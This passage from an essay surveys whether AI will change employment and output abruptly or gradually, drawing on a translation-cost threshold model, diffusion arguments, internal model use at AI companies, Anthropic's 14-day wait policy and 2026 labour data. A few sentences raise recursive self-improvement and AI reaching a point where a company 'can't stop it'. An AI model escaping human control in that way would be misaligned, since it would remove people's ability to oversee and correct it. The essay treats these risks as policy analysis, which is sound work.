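| Cost per book | $18,000 | $15,000 | $7,800 | $6,540 | $5,000 | $250 |
| Hours of human work per book | 300 | 250 | 130 | 109 | 0 | 0 |

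At about 97.4 per cent accuracy, publishing without a check becomes the cheapest option, and human work falls from 108 hours per book to none. Checked and unchecked books cost the same at that point, so the cost doesn't jump, but above it each extra percentage point of accuracy saves $2,500 a book, up from $180.

Employment doesn't have to fall smoothly before that point either. If cheaper translation attracts enough new customers, the firm might hire more translators while people still check the machine's work, and then dismiss them all. Infante notes that real sentences vary in difficulty and errors vary in cost, which would make the switch less abrupt than in the model.

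The model also suggests that being able to copy the machine matters more at the switch than AI Impacts allows. While people have to check every book, the number of checkers limits how many copies the firm can use. A hundred translators can check about 1,670 books a year if each works 1,800 hours. After the switch, the firm can publish as many books as its computers can translate. If translators are scarce and publishers have a backlog, output could jump even without a sudden change in the cost of a book. The same may be true of AI research, where skilled researchers are so scarce that Meta offered enormous pay to attract them in 2025.

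Infante sees a similar switch in self-driving cars. Waymo had cars that could drive demonstration routes without help in 2010, but it took about fifteen more years to remove the safety driver. Until then, better software made the driver's job easier but didn't let the company run a fleet of driverless taxis. Even after that, the human role may not have ended all at once. One reader pointed out that at Cruise, another self-driving company, each remote worker was monitoring 15 to 20 cars in 2023. Waymo can copy its software in moments, but it needs a car for each copy.

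AI Impacts answers this kind of example by looking at a broader measure of success. A new technology can be the first of its kind without greatly improving anything important, because people usually had other ways to get the same result. The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, but the width of flying machines wasn't important to anyone. In Infante's model, the broader measure is the cost of a translated book, which doesn't jump. The answer therefore works fairly well for value, but not for employment in the occupation.

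### Does diffusion take decades?

A company can copy software much faster than its customers can change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, argue that for this reason no level of AI capability will have a sudden effect on the economy. They contrast artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the first nuclear weapons, which everyone could see worked and which changed world politics almost immediately. They argue that AGI would be neither obvious to everyone nor immediate in its effects, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

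Their main evidence is that electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread after the main technical advances. Companies first had to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and societies had to develop laws and norms. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3 per cent a year and was remarkable for how long it continued.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to defining AGI by its effect on work. In 2018, OpenAI defined it as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that no laboratory test could show that a system meets this definition, because its performance at work depends on how people use it. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, and they think society shouldn't and won't. For the same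 reason, a competition threshold can't be a property of an AI system alone, since a change in the law could move it without any change in the technology.

I would put less weight on the historical comparison.

Factories had to install wiring and new machines to benefit from electricity, whereas most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, far faster than earlier technologies spread. That revenue was still only about 0.03 per cent of world output. If it tripled every year, it would take four years to pass 2 per cent.

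How quickly AI spreads depends largely on whether it works as a tool or as a replacement worker. A firm has to reorganise itself to get the most from a new tool, but it could give a replacement worker an existing job with the same instructions and manager. Such a worker could also help write the software and training materials that firms need before they can adopt AI widely. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that AI agents can be "drop-in replacements" for people without careful evaluation and integration. Korinek and colleagues found that people use AI for only about a tenth of the work it can do, which fits this view. But that figure comes from AI that still needs supervision, and adoption might speed up when it doesn't.

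Even an AI that could do most of today's work might not cause sudden mass unemployment, because people move to tasks that machines can't yet do as machines make other tasks cheap. Workers have adapted to past automation this way, but it requires that such tasks exist and that people can learn them quickly enough. A translator who loses work to AI gains little by retraining as a copy-editor if AI takes over copy-editing a year later.

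Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning how well it solves specified tasks, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Power depends on what people allow the system to do, such as spending money or directing staff, so they reject the idea that human control becomes impossible at some level of capability. They expect businesses to have strong incentives to keep AI under supervision, and they want regulation to reinforce those incentives.

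Infante's translation firm shows why regulation might be necessary. The firm stops checking once the checks cost more than the mistakes, and it counts only the mistakes that hurt its own business. If the mistakes mostly harm other people, it will stop checking too early.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for one way that AI could bring abrupt change, which is recursive self-improvement. They doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, because progress also needs data, computing power and ideas that go against current fashion. But they accept that they could be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement could then cause "some discontinuities in impact" even if most of the economy adopted AI slowly. They want early-warning systems for such self-improvement. They add that AGI could arrive long before or long after it, so their concession concerns the threshold for automating AI research,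 not human-level AI in general.

### AI companies can adopt AI first

Most of the obstacles to diffusion are much smaller inside an AI company. The company doesn't have to find a buyer for the system or wait for a regulator to license it. Its staff know how the system works and can change it when it doesn't suit them. Much of their work is code, which computers can test quickly, and a failed experiment usually harms nobody outside the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI now does most of the programming at the biggest AI companies, though four years earlier it could hardly program at all. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with it.

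AI companies can also use models that nobody else has. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculates from METR's data that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one by an average of about 5 points on the company's capability index. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on a similar index makes AI research about 9 per cent more productive. If that estimate also held for Anthropic's index, a laboratory limited to public models would have lost about a third of its research productivity. Brinton proposes this limit, partly so that the public can see how capable the models used for the research are.

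AI research could therefore change fundamentally with little effect on total employment. Even if AI replaced all 10,000 or so employees of the leading AI companies, the lost jobs would equal only about 0.03 per cent of US white-collar employment. The pace of Anthropic's research has already roughly doubled without any such layoffs.

Companies still have to decide how many copies of the AI to run. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* says that copies working as researchers would compete for computing power with the experiments they propose. It estimates, very roughly, that AI companies use 60 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, 30 per cent for training and 10 per cent for experiments. If human researchers already have more good ideas than the company can test, copies that only supply equally good ideas would add nothing. Copies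 would probably still be useful, though, because they could also write the code and interpret the results. They may not need much computing power either. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by late 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of its computing power.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A company can also choose to delay adopting its own models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that AI development needs to slow down enough to be safe. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the essay's most specific commitment: for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment.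 *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

The wait for a new model delays research but doesn't stop it, because the staff can keep using the previous one. The setback grows with the pace of progress. A two-week delay sets research back by two weeks of progress at the ordinary pace, but by twenty weeks' worth if AI has made progress ten times as fast.

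Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that if the wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The second delay is longer presumably because each late model also delays its successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

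Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can't stop it, and calculates that the waits would gain 84 days in total. Even this assumes no progress during the waits. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same.

The policy supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people decide what a capable system gets to do. But it also shows that the delay can be short. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, whereas Anthropic had to make a deliberate decision to create a two-week delay. Competition limits how much longer any one company is willing to wait.

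### Jobs and output in late 2026

US white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown take these figures from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. The report estimates that there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would be if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. It attributes the gap to people employers never hired, and names AI as a possible cause alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

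The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend used to estimate it. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, got a number twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs* by extending the growth of 2015 to 2019 in a somewhat different set of industries. The timing also counts against blaming AI for the whole gap, since Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the decline began long before AI threatened jobs widely.

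Slow changes in staffing can also hide a threshold in AI's ability. Suppose AI suddenly became able to do all the work in an occupation, and employers responded only by not replacing the 10 per cent of workers who leave each year. After five years, 59 per cent of the workers would remain. Employment would decline gradually even though AI's ability had jumped, so a smooth employment curve is weak evidence that no threshold exists.

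New workers should feel such a change first. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that early employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates from the majors most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13 per cent. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. *You're (not) Hired*, which also uses Census data, finds that hiring of young workers in exposed industries dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. ChatGPT was then far worse than competent professionals at most work, so either AI affected hiring well before it reached human level, or something else caused much of the drop. The study finds some evidence that something else did, because some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

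Layoffs seem to account for little of the gap. Levanon thinks the missing jobs are mostly ones that employers never opened, or didn't refill when someone left. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that some layoffs that companies blamed on AI seem to have come from earlier over-hiring or a need for cash to invest in AI. Layoff counts also leave out the jobs that companies decided not to fill. They may show whether mass dismissals have begun, but they can't show how many workers AI could replace.

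Data on particular occupations come closer to testing for a competition threshold. The Daily Herald reports official figures for 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI. Employment in them fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing because of a health care boom, the fall was 1.6 per cent for the second year running. The newspaper also cites Goldman Sachs economists, who found that job openings had fallen below their pre-pandemic level in occupations where AI is most likely to substitute for workers. This is consistent with slow hiring, but employers may cut openings well before AI can do a whole job.

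Call centres are an even better place to look, because chatbots can do much of the work alone. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* finds that employment is 5.3 per cent below its peak in December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009. This looks like a lasting decline that began around the time chatbots became useful. But employment is falling by less than 2 per cent a year, much more slowly than one would expect if AI had become a cheaper substitute for most agents and employers had acted on it.

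Rogelberg, however, writes in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call-centre employment is still rising fast. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) finds that the Philippine outsourcing industry, with about 1.9 million workers, is still expanding, though that figure also includes information technology and other office services. Both reports could be compatible with Revelio's if companies are moving work from expensive countries to cheaper ones while the total shrinks. A worker in Manila costs much less than one in Ohio, so AI would match their costs at different times.

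Output figures are hard to interpret because building AI adds to them whether or not AI replaces anyone. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. That spending would add just as much to output if the data centres never did any useful work. Output per worker across the whole economy would be a better measure of whether AI was replacing workers on a large scale.
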